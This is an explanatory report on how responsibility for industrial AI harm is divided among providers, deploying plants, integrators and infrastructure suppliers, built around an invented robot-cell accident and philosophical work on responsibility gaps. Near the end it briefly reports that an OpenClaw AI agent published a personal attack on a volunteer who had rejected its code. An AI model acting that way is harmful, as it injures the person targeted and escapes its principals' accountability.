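# Who Is Responsible for Industrial AI: Providers, Users and Infrastructure Suppliers

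## Industrial AI and the companies behind it

Industrial AI is artificial intelligence used in factories, power stations, mines, waterworks and similar sites. Some systems only advise people. For example, a program analyzes a motor's vibrations to predict when a bearing will fail, and a technician decides whether to replace it. Others act directly, such as a camera system that finds a loose part in a box and guides a robot's gripper to it.

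Few plants build industrial AI systems alone. Typically, one company develops the software, another fits it to the machines on site, the plant runs it, and others supply the computers, networks and cloud services it runs on. If the system injures someone or ruins a week's production, each company controlled only part of the system and knows only part of what went wrong. EU law assigns duties by role, and US law and international standards sometimes divide the same duties differently.

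### Cyber-physical systems

A cyber-physical system joins software, sensors, networks and machines so that a computed output can move something in the physical world. *The Past, Present and Future of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Lee, 2015) credits Helen Gill of the US National Science Foundation with coining the term around 2006, and traces the idea to the mathematician Norbert Wiener's wartime work on aiming anti-aircraft guns automatically. Wiener used analogue circuits and mechanical parts instead of digital computers, but today's systems follow much the same principle of measuring, computing, moving something and measuring again.

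Engineers call this cycle a control loop. *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives a standard description. A sensor measures some property, such as the temperature in a tank. A controller compares the reading with a target value, the set point, and computes a correction. An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the correction, the temperature changes, and the sensor takes a new reading. A cycle lasts from milliseconds to minutes. One loop can also determine the set point of another, so an error in the first can affect the second.

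AI can interpret sensor data, as a camera system does when it classifies an image as "person" or "no person". It can also choose the set points, or stay outside the control loop and display recommendations on a screen. NIST counts even a pure monitoring system as plant technology because its purpose is to get a person to act on what it shows. A wrong output from such a system can therefore cause physical harm if someone acts on it.

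*Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) places predictive models mostly at the lower levels of a plant, among the devices, controllers and control rooms. It places large language models, the technology behind chatbots, mostly in the business offices above. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) wrote the paper with eight other US and foreign agencies.

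*Developing Industrial CPS* (Hoffmann, Malakuti and colleagues, 2021) describes a project to predict when switchgear will need maintenance. Switchgear is the equipment that breaks an electrical circuit when there is a fault. Infrared cameras inside the cabinet take heat images, and software combines these with physical models of the mechanical and electrical parts to make the predictions. Electrical engineers worked on the switchgear, physicists on the sensors and data scientists on the predictions. Such components have to work together, but companies have traditionally developed them separately, by different methods and at different speeds, and only later tried to combine them into one system.

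### How a plant differs from an office

Industry calls the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes operational technology, to distinguish it from the information technology (IT) used in offices. Both use computers and networks, increasingly of the same kinds, but people can reasonably expect quite different things from them.

Plant equipment usually lasts much longer than office IT. NIST puts the life of office IT at three to five years and that of plant control equipment at 10 to 15 years, sometimes longer. Hoffmann and colleagues give about 40 years for an energy company's switchgear. But machine-learning models need periodic retraining as the equipment and the process change, the same researchers point out, and a cheap sensor attached to a motor may wear out within a few years while the motor runs for decades. A plant that buys AI for a long-lived machine therefore depends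 on whoever can retrain it. The plant may have little choice about who that is. NIST notes that support for control equipment sometimes comes from a single vendor, and that a plant can lose this support by installing another company's software without the vendor's approval.

Stopping a plant is expensive too. Outages often have to be scheduled days or weeks ahead, and both the vendor and the plant need to test a software update before it is installed. Pressure to keep running can lead to deaths. After a worker died in 2016 at a car-parts factory of Ajin USA, OSHA (2023), the US workplace safety agency, blamed an employer that "took shortcuts to minimize downtime". The employer had failed to lock out the equipment, which means cutting its power and securing it against restarting. An AI system that raises false alarms adds to this pressure. CISA lists such alarms among the risks of AI in plants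 because they can halt production needlessly and distract the people on shift.

A developer of consumer AI can draw on huge numbers of similar photographs and texts, usually with some context attached. Machines produce mostly columns of measurements, and Tan and Hoffmann (2026), in *Navigating Ethical AI Challenges in the Industrial Sector*, explain why these are hard to pool. Each machine is engineered for its particular purpose, even when many others have the same build, so a developer cannot simply analyse their data together. Failures are the most important events for training a model, but they are rare because equipment owners work hard to prevent them. An accuracy figure from one plant is therefore weak evidence of how well a system will work at another. The figure can also become outdated at the same plant if a change in the production process causes drift, a loss of accuracy that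 occurs as conditions move away from those in which the developer trained and tested the system.

Engineers also value determinism. A deterministic model, in Lee's definition, has exactly one behaviour for given inputs, so an engineer can compare the finished machine with the model to judge whether it is correct and ready to ship. AI undermines this. Developers of language models usually build in some randomness on purpose, so the same question can get different answers. A trained image recogniser normally gives the same answer to the same image every time, but it may give different answers to two images that look alike to a person. Nobody has specified the right output for every combination of light, clothing and stacked boxes, and no test can cover them all.

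Customers have not adjusted their expectations to this. Drawing on research projects and customer discussions from 2017 and 2018, Hoffmann, Drath and Ganz (2021) reported in *Proposal for Requirements on Industrial AI Solutions* that buyers, especially in Europe, expect industrial AI to solve every case and make no errors. They add that neither a technical system nor a human expert can do that, and recommend that the system attach a measure of confidence to each output. Tan and Hoffmann write that plant operators and maintenance technicians turn software off the first time it produces a false output they cannot explain. This claim is based on professional experience rather than a survey, but it is plausible, and turning the software off is not always a mistake.

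A wrong output from industrial AI can hurt people. NIST ranks human safety as a plant's first concern and protection of the process as its second, whereas an office's first concern is its data. CISA warns that when AI directly influences a plant's controls, a problem can escalate before the operators notice it. The agencies also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in plants.

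### Providers, users and the companies between them

Tan and Hoffmann distinguish three roles that industrial companies can have in AI. A company can use AI in its internal processes, either as a tool for staff (an office assistant, a translation program) or in supporting functions such as procurement, human resources and customer relations. It can provide AI for industrial production, for example to check quality or optimise a process. It can also enable others to use AI by supplying communication networks, connected devices, cloud services or edge computers, which process data close to the machines. They note that providing and enabling often overlap because industrial products tend to combine hardware and software.

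Tan and Hoffmann both work in corporate research at ABB in Germany, a company that sells automation and electrical equipment to industry. They disclose this and state that their opinions are not necessarily their employer's. ABB is a provider, and the scheme takes a provider's point of view. Its "user" is a company that uses AI in the office. A plant that buys an AI system for its production line has no clear place in the scheme. "Internal processes" could be read to include production, but neither of the two subdivisions Tan and Hoffmann give includes it. Elsewhere in the chapter they mention an "AI customer", who signs contracts about data, and write at length about winning that customer's trust, but they never make the customer one of the scheme's roles.

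The chapter concerns research and development, so it concentrates on the two roles in which industrial companies do their own. But the omission is serious when the question is who answers for harm, because the plant decides where the system goes, who works next to it and whether anyone follows up on a warning.

This report focuses on that plant, and "user" means the company that runs the AI system in its own plant. EU law calls this company the deployer. The provider is the company that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. "Infrastructure supplier" replaces Tan and Hoffmann's "enabler" and also covers companies that supply a base model, a general AI model that others adapt to a particular task. The legal tests for these roles are more exact, and a company can move from one role to another without intending to.

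Two more parties are necessary. One is the integrator, which combines machines, software and safeguards into a working installation at the user's site. It may buy the parts from several vendors, and according to Hoffmann and colleagues, each vendor keeps its own technical and commercial connection to the end user. After the integrator leaves, the plant can find itself dealing with half a dozen suppliers, none of which sold it the whole system. This matters because sound parts don't always make a sound system. Vermesan, De Luca and colleagues argue in *Ethical Considerations and Trustworthy Industrial AI Systems* that subsystems that each comply with ethical requirements can interact in ways no developer anticipated, so somebody has to evaluate the whole system again whenever its context changes. The same reasoning holds for safety. At handover, the integrator may be the only company that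 has seen all the parts run together, and a year later it may no longer exist.

The operator is the employee who runs or supervises the machine or process. American documents often use the word for a company, as in CISA's "owners and operators", and a utility's duties are very different from those of an employee working its night shift. Operators are unlikely to have studied mathematics or computer science, and Hoffmann, Drath and Ganz conclude that developers should hide the system's complexity from them. That makes the system easier to use but can also make it harder for the operator to judge when it is wrong, which is why the researchers also ask for decisions that people can trace.

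One company may hold several roles at once. CISA distinguishes between buying a finished AI system, building one in house and having a vendor customise one. A plant that builds its own is both provider and user. This removes the boundary between two firms, but the plant's developers may have limited knowledge of either AI or manufacturing. *Trustworthy, responsible, ethical AI in manufacturing and supply chains* (2023), a research review, describes two typical situations in manufacturing companies: production engineers pick up AI as they go along, or AI teams have little background in manufacturing.

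CISA advises plants to define the roles explicitly and agree on them with the manufacturer of the AI system, the supplier of the control equipment and any integrator or service company. The advice is sensible but voluntary, and it assumes that the parties know which responsibilities they are dividing.

### Responsibility, accountability and liability

In November 2023 a robot killed a man at a vegetable-packaging plant in Goseong, South Korea. According to CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), he worked for a company that installs industrial robots and had come to check whether this one was working properly. Its arms gripped him and pressed him against a conveyor belt. Its sensors were meant to identify boxes, and security footage indicated that he had walked up to it holding a box. The police examined possible machine defects and human error, and said the robot was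 a simple machine without AI. Still, the case illustrates three distinct roles, those of the plant, the installer and the manufacturer.

Being responsible for something means having a duty to see to it, or deserving blame or credit for how it turned out. Someone in Goseong had a duty to keep the man out of reach of the arms while they could move. That may have been his employer, the plant, or both. Whether anyone deserves blame depends on what they did and what they could have known. CISA writes that "humans are responsible for functional safety", which rules out leaving safety to the machine but does not specify which people are responsible or which company they work for.

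Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. An investigating authority can be part of such a forum, and a company that did everything right may still have to answer to it. *Accountability in artificial intelligence* likewise defines the term as answerability. Vermesan and colleagues call for industrial AI that people can hold accountable for its output, "e.g., via the supplier". Under Bovens's definition, only the supplier can be accountable, not the AI, because software can store a record of what happened but has no conduct to justify and can't suffer consequences.

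Liability is a legal duty to compensate for harm or bear a penalty, with or without fault. Suppose the Goseong robot had a defect that no reasonable inspection would have found. The law might still make its manufacturer compensate the man's family, even though nobody had been careless. Or suppose a supervisor had told him to go ahead while the robot was live. The supervisor might deserve much of the blame but pay nothing, because the family's claim was against the company.

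### The robot cell example

If a trained model replaced the simple sensors in Goseong, more companies would be involved. The following case is invented, but the technology is plausible. Tan and Hoffmann describe robots whose controllers slow the arm when machine learning detects a likely collision with a person.

At a biscuit packing plant, a robot arm stacks boxes on pallets at the end of the line. Workers regularly enter the area around it, called the robot cell, to swap a full pallet for an empty one. The cell used to have a fence with a gate that stopped the robot whenever it opened. To avoid these stops, the plant bought an AI camera system. It sends images to an edge computer beside the cell, where a model classifies them. If the output is "person near", the robot's controller slows the arm to a speed at which it should not seriously injure anyone, and if the output is "no person",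 the arm runs at full speed.

The provider adapted another company's base model and trained it on images from its own test hall and the plants of three earlier customers. It warned in the manual that poor light and partly hidden people "may reduce performance", but gave no figures.

The integrator took down the fence, mounted two cameras, set the distance at which the arm should slow and connected the edge computer to the robot. It then had people walk into the cell from every side during the day shift, and the arm slowed each time. In its handover report it recommended a third camera for a corner where stacked pallets block the view, but the plant decided against the expense.

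Eight months later, after several customers complained about needless slowdowns, the provider released a new version of the model to reduce them. It had tested this version on its own images. A cloud service sent the update to the edge computer overnight, because the plant had agreed to automatic updates in its contract. That autumn the plant added a night shift, with half the hall lights off to save electricity, and issued dark grey jackets. It told none of its suppliers about these changes.

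One night in November a worker crouches in the corner behind a half-full pallet to free a jammed box. The cameras and the edge computer are working normally, but the output is "no person". The arm swings at full speed and breaks her shoulder. An operator is supervising three cells from one panel, with a stop button for each, and presses the one for her cell when he hears her shout.

Before the accident, the parties had the following knowledge.

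| Party | What it knew | What it did not know |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | In its own tests, the system missed partly hidden people several times as often as people in full view | The plant's new shift, lighting and jackets; the uncovered corner |
| Integrator | The cameras covered the corner badly | The provider's test figures; the later update |
| Plant (user) | The warning in the manual; the advice about a third camera; its own changes; an entry in the shift log, two weeks old, that the arm "didn't slow down for me" | The provider's test figures; how the update performed in its own hall |
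| Base-model supplier | Its model did worse on dark images, as it had stated in the technical documentation | That anyone relied on the model to protect people |
| Maker of the edge computer | The limits within which the hardware would work | What software the plant ran on it |
| Cloud company | It had delivered a file intact | What the file was for |
| Operator | A colleague had complained about the arm | That the system could miss a person without any sign on the panel |

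The edge computer kept the images from that night, and the provider still has the earlier version of the model. Nobody has yet run the images through that version, so it is unknown whether the system would have detected her before the update. Nobody has tested whether the new version would have detected her with the lights on, or with a third camera in the corner.

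## What makes a company responsible, and when no one seems to be

The injured worker at the biscuit plant could complain about seven parties. Each had some part in what happened, but it would be odd to blame them all equally, so assigning responsibility requires a reason for connecting a particular company with a particular injury. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) suggests allocating responsibility by each party's contribution, knowledge, control and capacity to prevent harm. The paper is mainly about online platforms, data protection and finance, but these criteria suit a factory just as well. Many people would add profit, on the grounds that whoever earns money from a risk should answer for it.

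All five are good reasons, but each faces a serious objection. A company free to choose its objection could argue its way out of responsibility for almost anything.

### Contribution

Blaming people for an accident makes no sense if they could not have avoided it by acting differently, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility*. The usual test is whether the harm would have happened without what the person or company did or failed to do.

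The problem with this test is that nearly everyone counts as a cause. The new version of the model would never have reached the plant without the cloud company, and there would have been nothing to update without the base model. The causes can go back even further. In *Ethical stakes of Industry 4.0*, Trentesaux and Caillaud imagine a researcher who publishes an AI that somebody else uses to develop a robot that kills a person.

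Thompson (2017), in *Designing Responsibility*, separates the claim that a person's conduct was among the many causes of an outcome from the claim that it deserves to be named as an important one. The second claim depends partly on what others could expect of that person. An oil company executive may have done less to cause a spill than the crew on the rig, but if the executive neglected a duty, it is fair to list that neglect among the main causes. Contributing to an outcome therefore makes a company a candidate for responsibility, but ranking the candidates requires another criterion.

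The but-for test can also leave no one responsible. Suppose the stacked pallets and the darkness were each enough to hide the worker from the cameras. Removing only one would not have prevented the accident, so under the test neither is a cause. Thompson therefore counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient cause been present. He also rejects the excuse that somebody else would have done the same thing. A provider might say that a competitor would have sold the plant a similar system anyway, but each competitor could say the same, and then nobody would be responsible for the sale.

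Thompson also advises describing the outcome narrowly. "Who caused the accident?" has no good answer, so it is more useful to ask "Who left the corner without a camera?", which has a fairly clear one.

### Knowledge

A company that knew of a danger and did nothing is easy to blame. But if responsibility depended only on what a company knew, companies would have a reason to avoid finding out about dangers. For example, a provider that never tested its system on people partly hidden from view would have no bad results to disclose.

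This is why people add "or should have known". On Thompson's account, ignorance is no excuse if it was deliberate or negligent, and a person can be responsible without having foreseen the specific mistake, as long as mistakes of that kind were probable. An executive who rewards crews for finishing fast should expect somebody to skip a safety step, even if the executive can't predict who or when.

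The "should have known" standard works well inside one company, where it is usually possible to say whose job it was to find out, but it is harder to apply between companies. Reed and colleagues give three reasons why a firm that uses AI may be unaware of a risk: a supplier may know of the risk and keep it confidential, the supplier may not realise that it has created one, or the risk may arise only when several companies' products are combined. In the first case the supplier is plainly at fault, and in the second it may have been careless. In the third, no company will discover the risk unless it examines the combination, so a company can't be blamed for not knowing until it has been decided, on some other basis, whose job it was to look.

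### Control

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, describes how control of an ordinary machine passes from its manufacturer to its operator through the operating manual. The manual sets out what the machine will do in normal use, so the operator can predict the results and decide accordingly. Someone who burns down the house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible because no one expects a candle to explode.

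If responsibility follows control, however, a provider can shed responsibility by letting customers choose the settings. Suppose the provider of the camera system adds a sensitivity dial from 1 to 10 and tells customers to pick the value that suits their site. At 10, the robot slows down for every passing shadow, so the plant lowers the value until the line keeps pace, and stops at 3. The provider knows that below 5 the model begins to miss people who are crouching, but the plant has no way of telling. The plant now controls the system in the sense that it chose the setting, so by this rule the provider is no longer responsible.

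One answer, which Reed and colleagues cite from the legal scholars Fraser and Suzor, is that a responsible party needs knowledge and the ability to control at the same time. On this view, the provider has transferred no responsibility until it explains what the numbers do. Similarly, *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "nominal responsibility" for cases where people are responsible on paper but lack the authority to intervene.

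But if a party must have both knowledge and control to be responsible, a provider that has only the knowledge and a plant that has only the control could both escape responsibility simply by not talking to each other. It is better to let knowledge and control each create duties. Whoever knows about a danger has to tell those who can act on it, and those who can act have to ask. The provider also exercised control when it decided to hand over the dial, and it remains answerable for that decision even if the plant chose the number.

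### Profit

Douglas, Lacey and Howard (2025) distinguish between those who decide on a risk, those who benefit from it and those who are exposed to it. In a self-employed carpenter's workshop, these may all be one person. At the biscuit plant, the company decided to replace the gate and benefited from the uninterrupted production, while the worker was within reach of the arm. It seems unfair for one party to receive the gains while another suffers the injuries.

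Still, making money from something is not wrongdoing. The maker of the edge computer profited from a device that worked perfectly. The worker gained too, since the plant paid her a wage. If profit determined responsibility, a young AI company that sold its system at a loss would be less responsible than an established one that sold the same system at a profit, which is absurd. Douglas and colleagues' scheme assigns ethical responsibility to the party that decides, whether or not it benefits. Profit is a more convincing reason to make a company pay than to blame it, and compensation rules can reflect that difference.

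### The ability to prevent harm

A company can sometimes prevent harm from a system it does not control. The plant cannot change the model, but it can put a fence around the robot. The base-model supplier cannot see the robot cell, but it could forbid customers from relying on its model to protect people.

The objection is that almost anyone can prevent almost anything if they spend enough. There is also a risk of penalising competence. A provider that sets up a team to monitor its customers' sites can prevent accidents that a lazier competitor would never hear about, and it would be perverse if the diligent company had more to answer for as a result. Douglas and colleagues write that an attribution of responsibility should be fair, meaning that those responsible know what they are doing and are free to act, and effective, meaning that it encourages the right behaviour. Burdening only diligent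 companies would be ineffective because it would discourage diligence. The natural solution is to judge each company by what it could have done at a reasonable cost, whether or not it had equipped itself to do it.

### The cheapest cost avoider

The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi built a theory of accident law around this comparison of costs. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970) he argued that the law should keep down the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. The burden should therefore fall on the cheapest cost avoider, the party that can reduce this combined cost most cheaply, without anyone having to establish who behaved badly.

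For example, suppose that accidents in a robot cell cause an average of €20,000 of harm a year at each plant. The provider could remove 80% of that harm by improving the model's detection of partly hidden people, at a cost of €2,000 per plant per year. The plant could achieve the same reduction by putting up a fence, but this would cost €9,000 a year, mostly in lost production. Either measure would leave €4,000 of harm a year, so the total annual cost would be €6,000 with the provider's fix and €13,000 with the fence. The provider is therefore the cheapest cost avoider.

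Suppose instead that the danger comes from the plant's lighting. The model works well in a bright hall, but the plant turns off the lights at night, and retraining can't make the model detect a person in an image that is nearly black. The provider's fix still costs €2,000 but now prevents only 10% of the harm, or €2,000, so it saves exactly what it costs. A fence works equally well in the dark, so the total with a fence is still €13,000. The plant is now the cheapest cost avoider, although the provider is selling the same product and neither measure has changed in price.

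| Measure | Cost of measure | Harm left if the model is the problem | Total | Harm left if the lighting is the problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | €0 | €20,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 | €20,000 |
| Provider's fix | €2,000 | €4,000 | €6,000 | €18,000 | €20,000 |
| Fence | €9,000 | €4,000 | €13,000 | €4,000 | €13,000 |
| Both | €11,000 | €800 | €11,800 | €3,600 | €14,600 |

The last row assumes that each measure removes its usual share of whatever harm the other leaves.

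The result depends partly on facts that have little to do with anyone's conduct. The provider's fix is cheap because many customers share the expense. If the work costs €200,000 a year, 100 plants pay €2,000 each. With only 20 plants, the price is €10,000 each, the total rises to €14,000, and the fence becomes the better choice even when the model is the problem. The result also depends on which options are considered. If the lighting is to blame, leaving the lights on might cost €3,000 a year in electricity and be better than either measure.

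In practice, neither company can make this calculation alone, because only the provider knows how often its model misses people and only the plant knows how dark the hall is. To address this, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff asked in 1972 which party was in the best position to compare the costs and act on the result. That question is easier to answer, and it tends to place responsibility on whichever company can more easily get the missing information.

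### A risk the worker never accepted

Minimising total cost can leave a worker in danger. If the model is the problem and the provider fixes it, €4,000 of expected harm a year remains. A fence would remove €3,200 of that but costs €9,000 a year, so total cost is lower without it. If a serious injury counts as €80,000, the remaining harm is equivalent to one such injury about every 20 years.

One can defend the calculation by arguing that workers accept such risks when they take the job, perhaps for slightly higher pay, but this is convincing only if they know about the risks. The worker in the example did not know that the cameras covered the corner badly or that the provider had replaced the model. Douglas and colleagues add that people with no say in a decision about risk depend on whoever makes it, and that this dependence can turn into domination. They also point out that an act can be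 wrong without harming anyone, as when someone drives recklessly and hits nobody. If they are right, compensating the injured worker does not fully address the wrong, and her uninjured coworkers also have a complaint.

Calabresi required accident law to be just, and treated justice as a limit on how far it could go in cutting costs. Finding the cheapest cost avoider is a good way to decide who should take a precaution, but a poor way to decide how much danger a worker should have to put up with. One sensible way to apply this is to fix the level of protection first and compare costs afterwards. Suppose society decides that the expected harm in a robot cell may not exceed €1,000 a year. If the model is the problem, only the fix and the fence together achieve this, for €11,000, so both companies have to act even though the fence costs more than it saves.

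### The responsibility gap

So far the difficulty has been choosing among companies that all have something to answer for. Matthias argues that with machines that learn there may be nobody to choose. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. It is only just to hold people responsible for something if they had control over it. They must have known the relevant facts and been free to choose between alternatives.
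2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The programmer can inspect and correct every line, and the manual enables whoever runs the machine to predict what it will do.
3. With a learning machine, the manufacturer loses control. A neural network, a program made up of many adjustable numerical connections, stores what it has learned in a form that nobody can read directly. If it goes on learning after delivery, its surroundings shape it in ways the manufacturer cannot foresee.
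4. Whoever runs the machine does not gain the control that the manufacturer has lost, because the machine is too fast to supervise or has information that the person lacks.
5. Society will not do without such machines, because simpler ones cannot do the same work.

So learning machines will sometimes cause harm for which nobody can justly be held responsible. One of Matthias's examples is a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a costly meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own program since delivery.

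The argument is much weaker for the robot cell than for the lift. The camera model does not learn while in use. It changes only when the provider sends a new version, which the provider can test for as long as it likes before release. The claim that nothing simpler will do is also false at the biscuit plant, where a fence and a gate were enough for years. It is more plausible in planetary exploration, traffic control and automated medical diagnosis, the fields Matthias had in mind.

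The main question, though, is how much a company has to foresee. In a footnote, Matthias considers statistical knowledge, for example that 97% of lifts operate within 1% of their best performance, and dismisses it because it does not guarantee that a particular machine will make no error. This is much too quick. If an employer knows that one in every hundred ladders in the storeroom has a cracked rung, nobody excuses the employer for not knowing which. People apply Thompson's standard elsewhere, that mistakes of the kind were probable, and a provider that has measured how often its model misses people easily meets it. In another footnote, Matthias comes close to conceding this by allowing that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lifts without a proper warning about their dangers.

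Part of the argument still holds. If the provider tests thoroughly and publishes the results, the plant takes every reasonable precaution, and the system still fails to detect someone, then probably no one is to blame. But Matthias says this happens with ordinary machines too, and society then spreads the cost through taxes and insurance. With AI, such cases might become more common. If everyone involved had a valid excuse for a growing share of factory injuries, workers would still have good reason to object.

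*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) says that Matthias described only one of four gaps, the one in culpability, or deserved blame. A second gap arises when people cannot explain to one another what they did and why, because part of the explanation lies inside an opaque system. A third arises when public bodies cannot explain their decisions to citizens. The fourth, a gap in active responsibility, arises when people who design or use AI do not realise that they have a duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. For a factory, this last gap is arguably the most important, because it exists before anyone gets hurt. When the plant switched off half the lights, the managers were thinking about the electricity bill and did not realise that they were changing a safety system.

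According to Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, gaps in blame matter because the more people have a legitimate excuse, the less reason they have to work at safety and the less likely victims are to be compensated. They add that people who are angry but have no proper target may blame a scapegoat.

### Many hands

This problem also arises without learning machines. Thompson (1980) described it in governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision in so many ways that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible, and called it the problem of many hands. It differs from Matthias's responsibility gap, in which nobody meets the conditions for blame. When many people contribute, several may meet those conditions in part, but outsiders cannot tell who they are, or each person's share looks trivial compared with the damage.

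In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea of many hands to computers. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-wrote, describes many hands at four levels, all of which are present in the camera system. First, no single person in a software company is responsible for every decision. Second, different groups of engineers write different parts of the program and add software from outside. Third, the finished program depends on other programs that may be unreliable. Fourth, when software is joined to machinery, it can be hard to tell whether the code, the machine or the connection between them was at fault. Machine learning involves still more people, since a provider often starts from a base model that many others built.

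Nissenbaum observed that the most visible cause of a mishap often lies far from the place where someone made the decision. At the biscuit plant the visible cause is a robot arm and the nearest human being is the operator, whereas the decisions about the third camera, the update and the lights were all made earlier, in offices. (Why blame so often ends up with operators is a subject of its own.)

Cooper and colleagues also discuss how "bugs" serve as a convenient excuse. Programmers have long presented errors as an inevitable part of software, and machine learning makes the excuse more respectable because every trained model makes some errors. In their hypothetical example, a system for detecting skin cancer has an expected accuracy of 94%. Whenever it gets a patient wrong, the developers can truthfully say that they always expected some mistakes. But the same figure can count against them,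 because a company whose own tests lead it to expect six errors in every hundred cases should plan for them.

Cooper and colleagues regard tracing harm through a chain of reused models as a solvable technical challenge. That seems right for a system whose parts have version numbers and whose inputs somebody has saved, but it doesn't help where nobody kept those records.

### Replies to the gap

Some philosophers deny that technology creates a responsibility gap. Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), treats moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can take in new kinds of machine. Kiener (2025) goes further and argues that AI produces an abundance of responsibility, with numerous people and organisations responsible for the same harm. This fits the robot cell rather well, because one party's responsibility does not shrink when others are responsible too. If two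 people each leave a gate unlocked and a child wanders onto a railway line, neither is less to blame because of the other.

However, an injured worker is not much better off with six responsible companies that each blame the other five than with none. If Kiener's argument is correct, the problem shifts from whether anyone is responsible to how to deal with so many responsible parties at once, which contracts, laws and courts can at least do something about.

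Another reply is to blame the company as a whole. Thompson sees some appeal in this because it avoids blaming individuals who could not have prevented the outcome, and because an organisation can do more than any individual to compensate victims and carry out reforms. Philosophers have argued about whether an organisation can be a moral agent, meaning something capable of moral choice, but Thompson thinks the answer matters little, since one can fine or condemn a company either way.

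Thompson objects to blaming only the organisation, because everyone in it is then equally guilty or equally excused, and nobody learns which decisions were bad. The commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 declined to assign individual blame, and Thompson therefore considers its report a worse guide for future decision-makers. The same objection applies to factory accident reports, which often contain phrases like "communication was insufficient".

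Treating companies as single agents has a further limit for industrial AI, because it solves the problem of many hands within each company but not between companies. Thompson's own proposal looks more useful here. After a failure, investigators should identify the defects in how the organisation was set up, then put named people in charge of watching for such defects and correcting them. Nobody had that job for the robot cell as a whole after the integrator left. These overseers need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the best-informed people are usually insiders. Thompson admits that this adds more people to a problem caused by having too many, but it will be clear whom to ask after the next failure.

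In a factory, the strongest reply is that deploying an unpredictable system is itself a choice. No one forced the plant to replace its gate with a model. Reed and colleagues discuss a legal version of this argument, which treats AI as a tool or agent that a company has chosen for a task. They also give the main objection, which is that the law does not hold people liable for every failure of their tools. Liability depends on whether they could have foreseen the failure and what precautions they took, and with AI that foresight is missing.

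A company can be responsible for deploying a machine even if it cannot predict what the machine will do. If it knows the machine is unpredictable, it also knows that people should not stand in the machine's way without other protection. Deploying the machine does not make the company guilty of whatever follows, but the company was in full control when it made that choice. The question is then whether it was reasonable to remove the safety fence, given how little anyone knew about the model's mistakes. People can answer that without understanding how the neural network works.

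A few philosophers would leave some responsibility gaps open. Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that such gaps are sometimes welcome. That may hold when every option is terrible, but it has little bearing on a plant that could have bought another camera.

### Do people disown what they help to build?

The worry about many hands is partly a prediction that people will stop feeling responsible for a result when the work is divided among them. Some evidence supports this, nearly all of it from interviews.

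For *Dislocated accountabilities in the "AI supply chain"*, Widder and Nafus (2023) interviewed 27 AI engineers in industry, open-source projects and universities about the questions that responsible AI guidelines tell engineers to consider, such as how a system might cause harm. The engineers often thought that these questions were not theirs to deal with, or that they lacked the power or ability to do so. They tended to regard the questions as work for the person before or after them in the chain. Building software from separate modules encourages this attitude, because modules are designed so that their makers need not know where they will be used.

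Nguyen and colleagues combined 15 research papers with interviews of 27 professionals, of whom 13 had technical backgrounds, 7 were legal experts, and 7 worked on the social side of AI. They sorted passages from both sources into 20 themes. One of the best supported was that responsibility gets lost between companies, with 24 passages from the papers and 24 from the interviews. They concluded that organisations can pass on blame at every boundary between them, through disclaimers, terms of service or the design of the product. One engineer compared AI developers to Boeing blaming a supplier for a failure, and imagined them saying, "I am just using someone else's component."

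Another theme, that practitioners have no contact with the standards meant to guide them, came up 20 times in the interviews and never in the papers. If this is common, some of what looks like evasion is ignorance, and writing more standards will not fix it.

This evidence is only suggestive. Both samples are small, and neither study focused on factories. Neither compared people who do divided work with people who build a whole system themselves, so the studies cannot show that the division causes the attitude. Engineers may disown results for other reasons, such as deadlines or a boss who does not want to hear about problems. Nguyen and colleagues reused interviews from a broader project and warn that their counts show how much material supports a theme, not how widespread it is. Interview answers about blame also do not measure how carefully people work.

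Nguyen and colleagues also make a bolder claim, that some arrangements of people, companies and AI make accountability impossible however hard anyone tries. They applied their 20 themes to OpenClaw, an open-source AI agent, after an OpenClaw agent published a personal attack on a volunteer who had rejected its code, and found 17 of them. For over a week, nobody could identify the person running the agent. In an industrial installation, by contrast, the parties are usually identifiable and have contracts with one another. Nguyen and colleagues themselves accept that clearer duties or new rules will remove many of the obstacles. The one that will remain is that an AI system cannot itself be answerable, but no one at the biscuit plant needs it to be.

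### Who is responsible for the broken shoulder

The plant bears some responsibility on every ground. Its decisions about the hall and the cameras added to the danger, and it had some warning from the manual, the integrator and the shift log. It could have stopped the robot at any time, and it was saving money on the things that made the cell dangerous.

The plant's best defence is that the warning in the manual was too vague to show how serious the weakness was. That is a fair complaint against the provider, but it does little to excuse the plant, because the log entry was reason enough to investigate whatever the manual said.

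The provider had the test results and left them out, though printing them would have been easy. It also controlled the model, and it released a version meant to slow the robot less often, which it had tested only on its own images. A provider should know that reducing needless slowdowns can easily mean missing more people.

Investigators can largely determine whether the update contributed to this injury by running the earlier version on the images stored on the edge computer. If it detects the worker, she probably would not have been hurt without the update. If it misses her too, the update made no difference that night, and the case against the provider rests on the missing figures and the original design. The effect of the lighting is harder to test because no one can photograph the same moment again with the lights on. But someone could crouch in the same corner, in the same jacket, with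 the lights on and the robot switched off. If the model detects that person, the plant's decision to save electricity was probably also a cause. Both companies' actions may turn out to have been necessary for the accident, in which case neither company can excuse itself by blaming the other.

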